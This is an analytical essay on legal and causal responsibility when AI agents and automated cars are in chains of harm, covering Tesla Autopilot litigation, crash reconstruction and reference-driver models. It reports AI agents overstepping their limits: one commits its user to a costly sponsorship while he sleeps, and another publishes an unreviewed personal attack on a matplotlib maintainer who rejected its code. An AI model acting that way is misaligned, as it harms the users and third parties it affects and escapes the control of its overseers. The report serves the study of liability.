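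McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla blamed him alone. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and did too little to make them pay attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Tesla did not have to cover the share of McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

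McGee's act was more direct than C's in D's accident, since he was driving the car that hit the victims. His negligence still did not end Tesla's liability. But Autopilot left the driver in charge, and the jury did not have to consider a system that chose its own way to reach a goal.

### Where did the agent leave the plan?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes handling such systems by comparing an agent's record of instructions and actions with the task a human gave it, to find where the two diverged. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that people act together only if their plans fit together and each responds to what the other does. Yao argues that software imitates a partner well enough for users to relax their supervision, but doesn't claim that it shares plans in Bratman's sense.

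The framework matches different kinds of interaction to rules that courts already apply to people.

| Interaction | Example | Existing rule | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person controls each step | A calculator or ordinary text editor | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The AI chooses how to reach a person's goal | An agent commits its user to a costly sponsorship | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the method |
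| A person follows the AI's advice | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professionals who rely on a consultant | The professional, if the system made its uncertainty clear |
| The AI abandons the person's goal | A companion chatbot starts to encourage self-harm | Employees who leave their duties for purposes of their own | The developer |

In the 2026 sponsorship case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao treats this as an unauthorised way of pursuing Heyneman's own goal, so a court would need to decide whether he had a real chance to approve the commitment before the agent made it.

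To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the record:

1. Had a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or something that affected third parties?

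If a chain connects the agent's step to a goal it was given, the contractor rule applies, even if nobody authorised that step. If the agent was pursuing a new goal of its own, the rule about straying employees applies. The last question is whether the system should have stopped to ask for confirmation.

These comparisons better explain why a user might escape liability than why a developer should pay. A victim can sue a human contractor who does careless work, or an employee who leaves work to pursue a private quarrel. The victim can't sue an AI agent, so Yao needs a separate argument for holding the developer liable, which is that the developer built a system able to stray and didn't add safeguards. This is a product liability argument, and it would work about as well without the comparison to employees.

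Yao would judge developers by a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Agents would have to obtain confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, periodically check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep reliable logs. This standard suits an agent about to sign a contract, but it's less suitable for car A, whose passenger chose the destination but could hardly approve each use of the brakes.

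### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. By his account, the project required a human who understood each contribution, and the maintainers had set the task aside for newcomers. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and of rejecting the code out of prejudice and insecurity.

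The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI system work for long periods and send messages without supervision. Yao reports that the operator gave the agent broad freedom to find bugs, submit code, respond to other developers and write a blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not review the post before it appeared.

The agent published an apology. Shambaugh wrote about the attack and found that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed statements to Shambaugh that he had never made. A reporter had used AI tools while preparing the article, and one of the tools had produced the quotations. Ars Technica retracted the article and apologised. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment.

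None of this would have happened to Shambaugh if he hadn't rejected the code, so his rejection passes the but-for test, but he was no more at fault than B was for stopping. The agent's post is the triggering act, and the first injury is the damage to his reputation among readers who believed it. Their reactions don't break the chain, because persuading readers is a normal effect of such a post.

The operator is the most obvious defendant for that injury. Where California law applies, AB 316 would prevent the operator from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, but the victim would still need a valid claim. American defamation law protects many opinions about a person's motives, so the claim would depend partly on which statements in the post were false statements of fact. The EU directive would probably not help either, because it covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological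 harm, property and data, but not harm to reputation alone.

Yao divides the incident into stages. The agent was pursuing a human's goal when the operator gave it the task, but it moved towards a goal of its own when it began to write a personal attack. It then published the attack without review, which raises the question of whether a human should have confirmed it first. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer could bear primary liability if the system had no permission limits or review step.

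That division is harder to apply here than it looks. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run themselves, so an operator can remove a safeguard that the developers included. In this case, the operator was also both user and deployer. Shambaugh did not know whom he could sue until the operator came forward.

The false quotations are further down the chain. The agent's post was still a but-for cause of them, because Ars Technica would have had no story without it. The reporter's mistake was careless, not deliberate, and ordinary negligence doesn't usually count as a superseding cause. But the operator probably isn't liable for the quotations under the harm-within-the-risk test. Letting an agent publish unreviewed posts is risky because it may publish something false about a person. A journalist misquoting that person in an article about the attack is a different risk, which came from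 the site's own use of AI.

### Whom do people see as the cause?

Jurors in such a case bring their own ideas about machines. Carro and Lagnado studied such ideas in five online experiments with British and American participants, using the earlier story of an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. They rated each party separately, so the ratings are not shares of a total.

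In the first experiment, 50 participants judged a story in which an innocent user asked only for money. They rated the AI higher than the user both as a cause (80.4 versus 42.2) and for blame (78.4 versus 45). They put the chance of the losses at 38% without the user's contribution and 16% without the AI's. The user's request started everything in the story, so participants may have reached the 38% figure by imagining that the AI would have done the same for somebody else.

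Carro and Lagnado then varied who chose what, and in a third experiment with 160 recruits they swapped the human and AI roles. The table gives the average causation ratings. The last two rows are approximate because the paper reports slightly different averages in its text and its table.

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
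| AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92 | 26 |

Participants saw the human as the greater cause of the crime, whether the human ordered it and the AI carried it out or the other way around. In the experiment with Adam and Ben, by contrast, participants assigned more responsibility to the person who carried out the killing than to the one who ordered it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order.

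When the first party had an innocent goal, participants held whoever chose hacking more responsible, whether that was a human or an AI. In this sense, people treat an AI's choice as weakening the link to its user. But the user had done nothing wrong and the AI had broken the law, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from the AI's independence. Giving the AI more independence by letting it choose the goal too made no significant difference.

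The fourth experiment added a developer. In the first version, the developer had ignored a danger found in testing, and the user ordered the hacking. In the second, the developer skipped the tests, and the user only asked for money. Participants saw the developer as a strong cause in both versions, although it was further from the losses than the AI. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's. The user's ratings fell more in the second version, even though it added that the user had left the AI unsupervised.

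The results suggest that jurors may not accept "the AI did it" as a defense from a company that builds agents, even if they think it's true, because they may see both the AI and its developer as causes. The results are more encouraging for someone who uses an agent, since mentioning the developer's carelessness may reduce the user's share of the fault. The effect on damages is less clear because Carro and Lagnado did not ask who should pay. A juror who rates the AI at 80 in a survey would have to assign that responsibility to a person or company in court.

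## How is a traffic chain reaction involving an automated car reconstructed?

An investigator has to work out what happened, and in what order, before anyone divides the fault for a crash. In D's accident, the investigator would want to know when car A braked and how hard, how much room B and C had left themselves, and when C looked up from the phone. No single record covers all this, so the investigator has to combine several.

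### The records and their clocks

Video is often the best place to start, because one camera can capture several road users at once. It doesn't show why any of them braked, so investigators also need data from the vehicles. Most modern cars have an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of speed and braking data around an impact. Car A wasn't in a collision, so its recorder may have saved nothing. An automated driving system also keeps its own logs, which can show what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and what braking commands the software sent.

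The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, relies on data recorded by the vehicles. After a Tesla ran into a parked fire engine in California, the NTSB used the driver's statements and data downloaded from the car to establish that its Autopilot system was on. In another case, a car changed lanes to avoid a stationary Honda. Moments later, a Ford behind that car, in a hands-free driving mode, hit the Honda, whose driver died. From the recorded data, the NTSB found no braking or steering by the Ford's driver or its software before the impact.

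Police reports add witness statements and an officer's view of who broke which rule. In the United States, companies must also report some crashes to the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a car is involved in a crash if its braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. Car A therefore counts as involved even though it made no contact. Because C hit a cyclist, the company would have to report the crash within five days of hearing about it, but it might never hear about it if car A drove on and nobody complained.

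These reports are better treated as leads than as findings. Companies must file them even if they haven't verified the facts, and can ask NHTSA to keep the crash description confidential. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. The data also don't include mileage, so they can't show which company's cars crash most per mile.

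Each record has its own clock. To combine the records, an investigator looks for an event that appears in more than one, such as an impact that shows up as a jolt in a car's data and as contact on video. The investigator sets that moment as time zero and times everything else in seconds before or after it. Speeds can be used to check the result, because the speed calculated from the time a car takes to pass between two lane markings on video should match the speed in its log. At 55 miles an hour, a car moves about 0.8 metres between frames of ordinary video, so video is precise enough for most purposes. A police report that gives the time to the nearest minute is too imprecise, because cars A and E braked only a second apart.

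### The Bay Bridge pileup

On 24 November 2022, a Tesla Model S was travelling at about 55 mph on the San Francisco Bay Bridge. It signalled left, moved into the far-left lane and braked sharply. The vehicle behind hit it, and more collisions followed. Citing the highway patrol, McFarland reports in *Tesla ‘full self-driving’ triggered an eight-car crash, a driver tells police* that the Tesla slowed to about 20 mph, eight vehicles crashed and nine people were treated for minor injuries. The driver blamed "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's driver-assistance software, which despite its name requires a human to pay attention and take over when necessary.

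Each kind of evidence about the crash covers a different part of it. The Intercept later obtained surveillance video, and a Reuters story in Claims Journal gives further details of the police findings. *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* (McFarland, January 2023) describes the data NHTSA had released.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
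| Driver's statement | Full Self-Driving was on and malfunctioned | Whether that is true |
| Police report | The Tesla made an unsafe lane change and was slowing to a stop | Whether the software was on |
| Surveillance video | The Tesla changed lanes and braked abruptly | Whether the driver or the software braked |
| NHTSA data | A driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash | Which system, and whether it was still on when the car braked |

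In thirty seconds at 55 mph, the Tesla would have covered about 740 metres, and a driver can switch a system off in much less time. Notebookcheck's *Government investigation finds Tesla FSD was indeed engaged during the Bay Bridge* nevertheless presented the NHTSA data as official confirmation that Full Self-Driving was on, although the data didn't name the system. A highway patrol spokesperson had told McFarland that the police would not determine whether Full Self-Driving was active and that Tesla would have that information.

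The public evidence therefore does not show whether the driver or the software applied the brakes. If the driver did, the chain began with a human act and we can learn little about AI from the pileup. If the software did, the reason is still unknown. Notebookcheck mentions a theory that the software mistook a new warning light near the tunnel for a traffic light, but journalists who tried to reproduce the mistake at the same spot could not. Their failure is weak evidence against the theory, since the traffic, the light and perhaps the software had changed.

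The police also wrote that the driver should have taken over if the software malfunctioned. That is a judgment about fault, much like the jury's view of McGee in the Tesla case in Florida, and it doesn't help establish whether the driver or the software braked.

The reported speeds also conflict. The Tesla was traveling at 7 mph at the time of the crash according to NHTSA's data, but at about 20 mph according to the police. Both figures could be right if they describe different moments, because the car was still slowing. The difference matters for judging the drivers behind it.

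### How much room did the followers need?

Suppose one car is following another at a steady distance when the leader brakes. The driver behind reacts after *r* seconds and then copies the leader's braking exactly. The follower passes through the same speeds as the leader, but *r* seconds later, so it spends *r* seconds longer at the original speed and *r* seconds less at the lower one. Once both have slowed down, the gap between them has shrunk by:

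*r* × (original speed − lower speed)

How hard the leader brakes doesn't matter as long as the follower brakes equally hard. The table shows how much of the gap disappears when the leader brakes from 55 mph.

| Leader slows to | Reaction time 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 15.6 m | 23.5 m | 31.3 m |
| 7 mph | 21.5 m | 32.2 m | 42.9 m |
| 0 mph | 24.6 m | 36.9 m | 49.2 m |

A driver who follows 0.8 seconds behind another car at 55 mph has a gap of 19.7 metres. If the car ahead slows to 20 mph and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the driver needs a gap of 23.5 metres to avoid a collision, so the cars collide. They would not have collided if the car ahead had kept its speed, or if the driver had started 25 metres back. The braking and the short gap are both but-for causes of the collision, just as the false braking and C's driving were both causes of D's injury.

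Whether a gap is too short depends on how fast the driver reacts and how much the car ahead slows. At the same 19.7 metres, a driver who reacted within about 1.25 seconds would have avoided a collision. A driver following 27 metres (1.1 seconds) behind would have avoided a car that slowed to 20 mph but hit one that slowed to 7 mph. The choice between the police figure and NHTSA's could therefore determine whether a reconstruction finds that a particular driver was following too closely to avoid a crash.

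Reaction times vary too. In an analysis of another crash, published by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent allowed 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a hazard the driver expects and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. The Bay Bridge crash fits neither case exactly, because it happened around midday and few drivers expect traffic in the fast lane to stop.

The calculation fits the Bay Bridge crash imperfectly because the Tesla had just changed lanes, so the driver directly behind it didn't choose the gap. If the Tesla moved in 15 metres ahead and braked at once, it created the short gap and, by braking, the need for a longer one. A witness said "there was nowhere to go" after the sudden stop, according to KTVU's *Tesla driver blames self-driving mode for 8-vehicle crash on Bay Bridge*.

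A crash can stop a car much faster than its brakes can, so drivers further back may be unable to slow as quickly as the car ahead. In the extreme case where the car ahead stops dead, a driver at 55 mph with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs about 80 metres to stop, assuming hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. That is a gap of more than three seconds. Some drivers in a pileup may therefore have kept a distance that most people would call safe and still crashed, so an investigator should measure each gap from the video before blaming the driver for following too closely.

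### Does it matter who hit whom?

People often assume that the driver who hits another car from behind is at fault. Most serious crashes involving the robotaxi company Waymo look like this. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read the reports on 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle had struck the Waymo from behind:

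- 24 while it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light
- 13 while it was moving
- 6 while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle
- 4 after it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger
- 1 when a speeding car hit a line of stopped cars

The gap calculation shows why this count can't establish causation. A car can receive the same dent whether it braked for a child or for no reason. When a Waymo is hit while stopped at a red light, its stop is a but-for cause of the collision, but nobody would blame the software, for the same reason that nobody blames B. The crashes into moving Waymos are harder to judge without knowing how sharply each Waymo had slowed and why.

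In a couple of cases, according to the review, the car may have braked for something that wasn't there. One Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. Another started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo's report gave no reason. Sorting the crashes only by point of impact would group these with crashes in which the car was hit while waiting at a red light.

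A count of struck cars also omits chains in which the automated car makes no contact, as in two of the 78 crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it safely. Then an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

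That crash has much the same structure as D's accident. Four vehicles got past the obstacle, so drivers could cope with it, and the SUV driver's error probably contributed to the crash. The obstacle could still have been dangerous, because if one driver in five makes a mistake when a car blocks the lane, leaving the car there for two minutes makes such a mistake likely.

Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Even if that estimate is right, investigators can't use it to determine whether a particular stop caused a particular crash.

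### A wrong answer beside a school bus

Other drivers may also react to an automated car by copying it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children from the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary, video-based account of what happened next.

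The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody crashed, and the Standing General Order requires reports only of crashes, so it was fortunate for investigators that the bus had outside cameras, including some on its stop arms.

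The assistant's answer is an obvious possible cause of the Waymo's mistake, since the car was standing still before it and moved afterwards. The software is another possible cause, because Waymo had already recalled it over a defect that could make cars pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after the company said it had installed the fix. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out why. If some of those cars moved off without human advice, training the assistants better won't be enough to prevent such incidents.

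Four of the five other cars passed while the Waymo was still lawfully stopped, so it could not have led those drivers to break the law.

Only the car behind could have copied the Waymo's pass, but the sequence alone doesn't show that it did. Illegal passing is common, with School Bus Fleet citing a 2025 survey estimate of about 39.3 million violations in a year, so the driver might have ignored the bus whatever the Waymo did. Or the Waymo might have been blocking an impatient driver, who passed the bus once it moved. In that case the Waymo's move could still be a but-for cause of the second violation, without any imitation.

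An investigator could look for signs that the driver copied the Waymo. The driver might say they took the Waymo's departure as a sign that it was safe to go. The video might show the driver waiting behind the Waymo despite an open lane alongside, then following as soon as it moved. If the Waymo blocked the driver's view of the bus, the driver would have had more reason to rely on the Waymo.

Researchers could get better evidence from many similar events. Using school bus video in which one car has stopped and another is waiting behind it, they could compare how often the second car passes the bus when the first stays and when it leaves. To separate copying from blocking, they would include only cases in which the second car had room to go around. Comparing Waymos with human drivers in the front position would show whether people trust an automated car's example more. The figure of 39.3 million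 can't replace these comparisons because it leaves out drivers who could have passed a bus but waited.

The passing cars may also have influenced the Waymo. According to the Reuters story in The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), they "prompted" the Waymo to ask its question. The NTSB gives only the order of events. Waymo's logs could show when the software decided to ask, and whether the other cars' behaviour affected that decision.

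### A chain that a human driver started

In the Cruise collision, the automated car was in the middle of the chain. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against the signal and stopped in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. That car hit her, stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

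Exponent, which Cruise had hired, reconstructed the event from the Cruise car's video and sensor data and set time zero at the car's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 21.5 feet from the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car orders braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
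| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The Cruise car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, concluded that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) calls a statement to this effect narrowly true but incomplete. A collision can have more than one but-for cause.

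Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had ordered full braking 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. It ordered braking about half a second later. Yet Exponent also wrote that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, two seconds earlier still. These statements are hard to reconcile, since an earlier reaction would have given the car more room to stop.

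Koopman starts before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and so includes the Cruise car's earlier acceleration, which a timeline starting at that impact leaves out. When she first walked across the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. If it had slowed down for her instead, as California's rules of the road appear to require, it would have been further back when the Nissan threw her into its path.

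Two errors in Cruise's system contributed to the dragging. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car where it was. The Nissan's driver was still a but-for cause of the dragging, but the most useful fixes were to Cruise's software and map.

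Where a recording ends can also change who seems responsible. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise responded by showing journalists a video that stopped just before its car hit the pedestrian, which made the Nissan's driver seem solely responsible. A 45-second video from the same car showed it dragging the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but criticised the company for expecting them to understand the longer video without an explanation, especially as poor internet connections had disrupted several screenings.

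Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but would not have driven on without checking. The first judgment depends on assumptions about how much such a driver would notice and how quickly they would react.

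## Could a careful driver have stopped the chain?

The reasonable driver Exponent imagined in the Cruise car's place is a *reference driver*, a model of a careful human that investigators use to judge whether someone could have avoided a crash. If a careful driver in C's seat would have stopped in time, C's driving helps explain D's injury. If that driver would have hit D too, C's mistakes made no difference, and the injury was due to something earlier, such as car A's braking or perhaps the layout of the road.

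The answer can depend on when the reference driver takes over. Suppose B and C are both travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with C 18 metres behind, when B brakes to a stop. C is looking at the phone and reacts after 2.5 seconds, while an attentive driver would react after 1.4. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the reaction time multiplied by the speed, as in the previous section.

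| Driver in C's seat | Gap when B brakes | Gap used up | Stops in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, on the phone | 18 m | 37.5 m | No |
| Attentive driver who takes over as B brakes | 18 m | 21 m | No |
| C, on the phone but further back | 31 m | 37.5 m | No |
| Attentive driver who takes over a minute earlier and drops back | 31 m | 21 m | Yes, with 10 m to spare |

If a simulation puts a careful driver in C's place at the last moment, that driver starts with C's short gap and can't stop either, so C seems not to be at fault. If it starts a minute earlier, the careful driver has time to leave a longer gap and can stop, so C seems to be at fault. The phone and the short gap each fail the but-for test, because either one alone would have kept C from stopping. The same is true of the match and the lightning in starting the fire, except that here both causes are C's doing.

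### Replacing one driver

A *counterfactual crash simulation* usually has three steps:

1. Reconstruct everyone's position and speed from the records.
2. Choose a moment, remove one driver, and put the reference driver in the same vehicle.
3. Let everyone else move as they did in reality, and calculate whether the vehicle still hits anything and how fast.

Besides working out the physics, which is the easier part, the analyst has to assume what the reference driver could see, how quickly they would react, whether they would brake or swerve, and that nobody else would have behaved differently.

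Waymo's best-known reference driver is NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This person is sober and alert and is already looking in the right direction. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) gives the response time as a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. It is short when a child runs out from behind a car and longer when the car ahead slows gradually. With an invented intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.8, a ramp-up time of 0.3 seconds gives a response time of 0.74 seconds, and a ramp-up time of 1.5 seconds gives 1.7 seconds.

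Waymo fitted the line to human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Raising the intercept makes the modeled driver respond more slowly, so Waymo can adjust it to make the comparison stricter or more lenient. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. To pass, Waymo's software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in each group of simulated scenarios.

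The test covers only conflicts that other road users start, so it would not catch car A's false braking. It also leaves out chain reactions in which a Waymo stops or changes lanes to avoid a collision and a driver who had no part in the original conflict then hits it, because estimating that risk would require probabilities for what other people do.

### A model that makes human mistakes

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a more detailed model called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON mainly predicts when a person reacts, while ReD also chooses between braking and swerving and can revise that choice. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. The paper's simulated driver expects other people to follow the rules of the road. When they don't, surprise builds up, and once it reaches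 a threshold the driver makes a new plan.

One of the study's simulations resembles C's situation. Both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the leader brakes. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds for surprise to build up and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake. The total is 1.4 seconds, the figure in the table above. In another simulation, with faster cars and a one-second gap, the driver brakes and swerves towards the next lane. A competent driver in C's position might therefore have swerved too, but the study did not test a case with a cyclist alongside.

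The model also reproduces human failures. In one scenario, an oncoming car cuts into the driver's lane at an angle that leaves no obvious way out. Most people who faced this in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. So "a careful driver could not have avoided it" may mean that the crash was physically unavoidable, or only that people can't think fast enough. Not thinking fast enough is a reasonable excuse for C, but a much weaker one for a computer that can compare more plans.

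### A formula for the following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, take a different approach. They work at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It sets out what a driver must do, whether or not most people do it. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

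*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, *d* is 0. The symbols are:

- *v* and *u*, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- *ρ*, the rear driver's response time
- *a*, the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *b*, the least hard it will brake afterwards
- *B*, the hardest the front car might brake

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, *ρ* is 1 second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. Then *d* = 15 + 1 + 28.9 − 14.1 = 30.8 metres, rounded to 31 in the table, so C's 18 metres was about 13 metres too short.

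The distance depends heavily on the chosen values. For an automated car that responds in half a second, it falls to 19.3 metres. If the front car might stop dead, as cars in a pileup can, the distance rises to 44.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, and warn that very cautious ones would stop traffic from flowing normally.

The rules for blame follow from the formula. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear driver has *ρ* seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front driver must not brake harder than *B*. A driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. Anyone in a collision who breaks these rules is responsible for it. C is responsible because C failed to restore a safe gap and then avoided one collision by causing another.

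RSS limits how hard car A may brake but doesn't require a reason for braking. With these values, car A could needlessly brake at 7 metres per second squared without breaking the rule, though a court could still find that negligent.

RSS also has trouble with cars that cause a collision without being in it. In an example from the paper, a car follows another at a safe distance. The leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the follower couldn't see, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower is not responsible, because drivers may assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. The leader broke the rules but hit nothing, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find it unclear whether the leader can be blamed.

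There is a proof that nobody collides if everyone follows the rules, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. But these proofs apply only to drivers who respond within *ρ* seconds, and C took 2.5 seconds.

### Counting the moves that remain

Another way to study avoidability is to count what each road user could still do. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George and colleagues, 2023) does this in a simulation where road users move around a grid. To measure B's effect on C, we count the moves C can make without a collision, given what B did. We then count again with B making a reference move, such as the one people would normally expect. The metric is the share of C's options that B's actual move took away:

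(C's options after the reference move − C's actual options) / C's options after the reference move

The result runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that B gave C extra options. Suppose C would have ten safe moves if B drove on but has only two when B stops. Then B's effect on C is (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8. C's responsibility for C's own path is the share of options that remains, which is 0.2.

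If C had kept a longer gap, B's stop might have left eight safe moves. B's score would then be 0.2 and C's 0.8. Tailgating therefore lowers C's measured responsibility and raises B's. This happens because the metric takes the cars' positions as given, including the short gap that C created. It also leaves out the phone. The metric can show how little room C had at the end, but it is a poor guide to fault. George and colleagues designed it for simultaneous actions, so an investigator would need another method to connect the swerve with car A's earlier braking.

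The metric also has trouble with overdetermination. If two cars block the same escape route, changing only one car's move doesn't reopen it, so both score zero. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the metric to groups of road users. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) replaces the grid with continuous movement and also uses the metric to guide decisions. That may be the better use, since a car could check how much room a manoeuvre would leave other people before making it.

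### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old got out of the last one and quickly crossed the street between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

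Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model.

A small difference in timing can produce that contrast. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the human starts about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo. If the model's response time is off by 0.2 seconds either way, the human's impact speed could be anywhere from about 9 to 17 mph. For comparison, Schumann and colleagues were pleased that their newer model generally came within 0.2 seconds of the median human response in a scenario they had not tuned it for.

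Koopman's more basic objection, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, is that a model like NIEON takes over only when the child becomes visible. A careful driver would already have slowed down, because children often run out between cars during drop-off. He quotes an NHTSA document listing other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for that setting.

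Koopman's objection is plausible. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Here that amount is 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 16. A car travelling at less than about 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked equally hard from the same spot. The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, but it had been 15 mph until about 40 feet earlier, less than two seconds' drive away.

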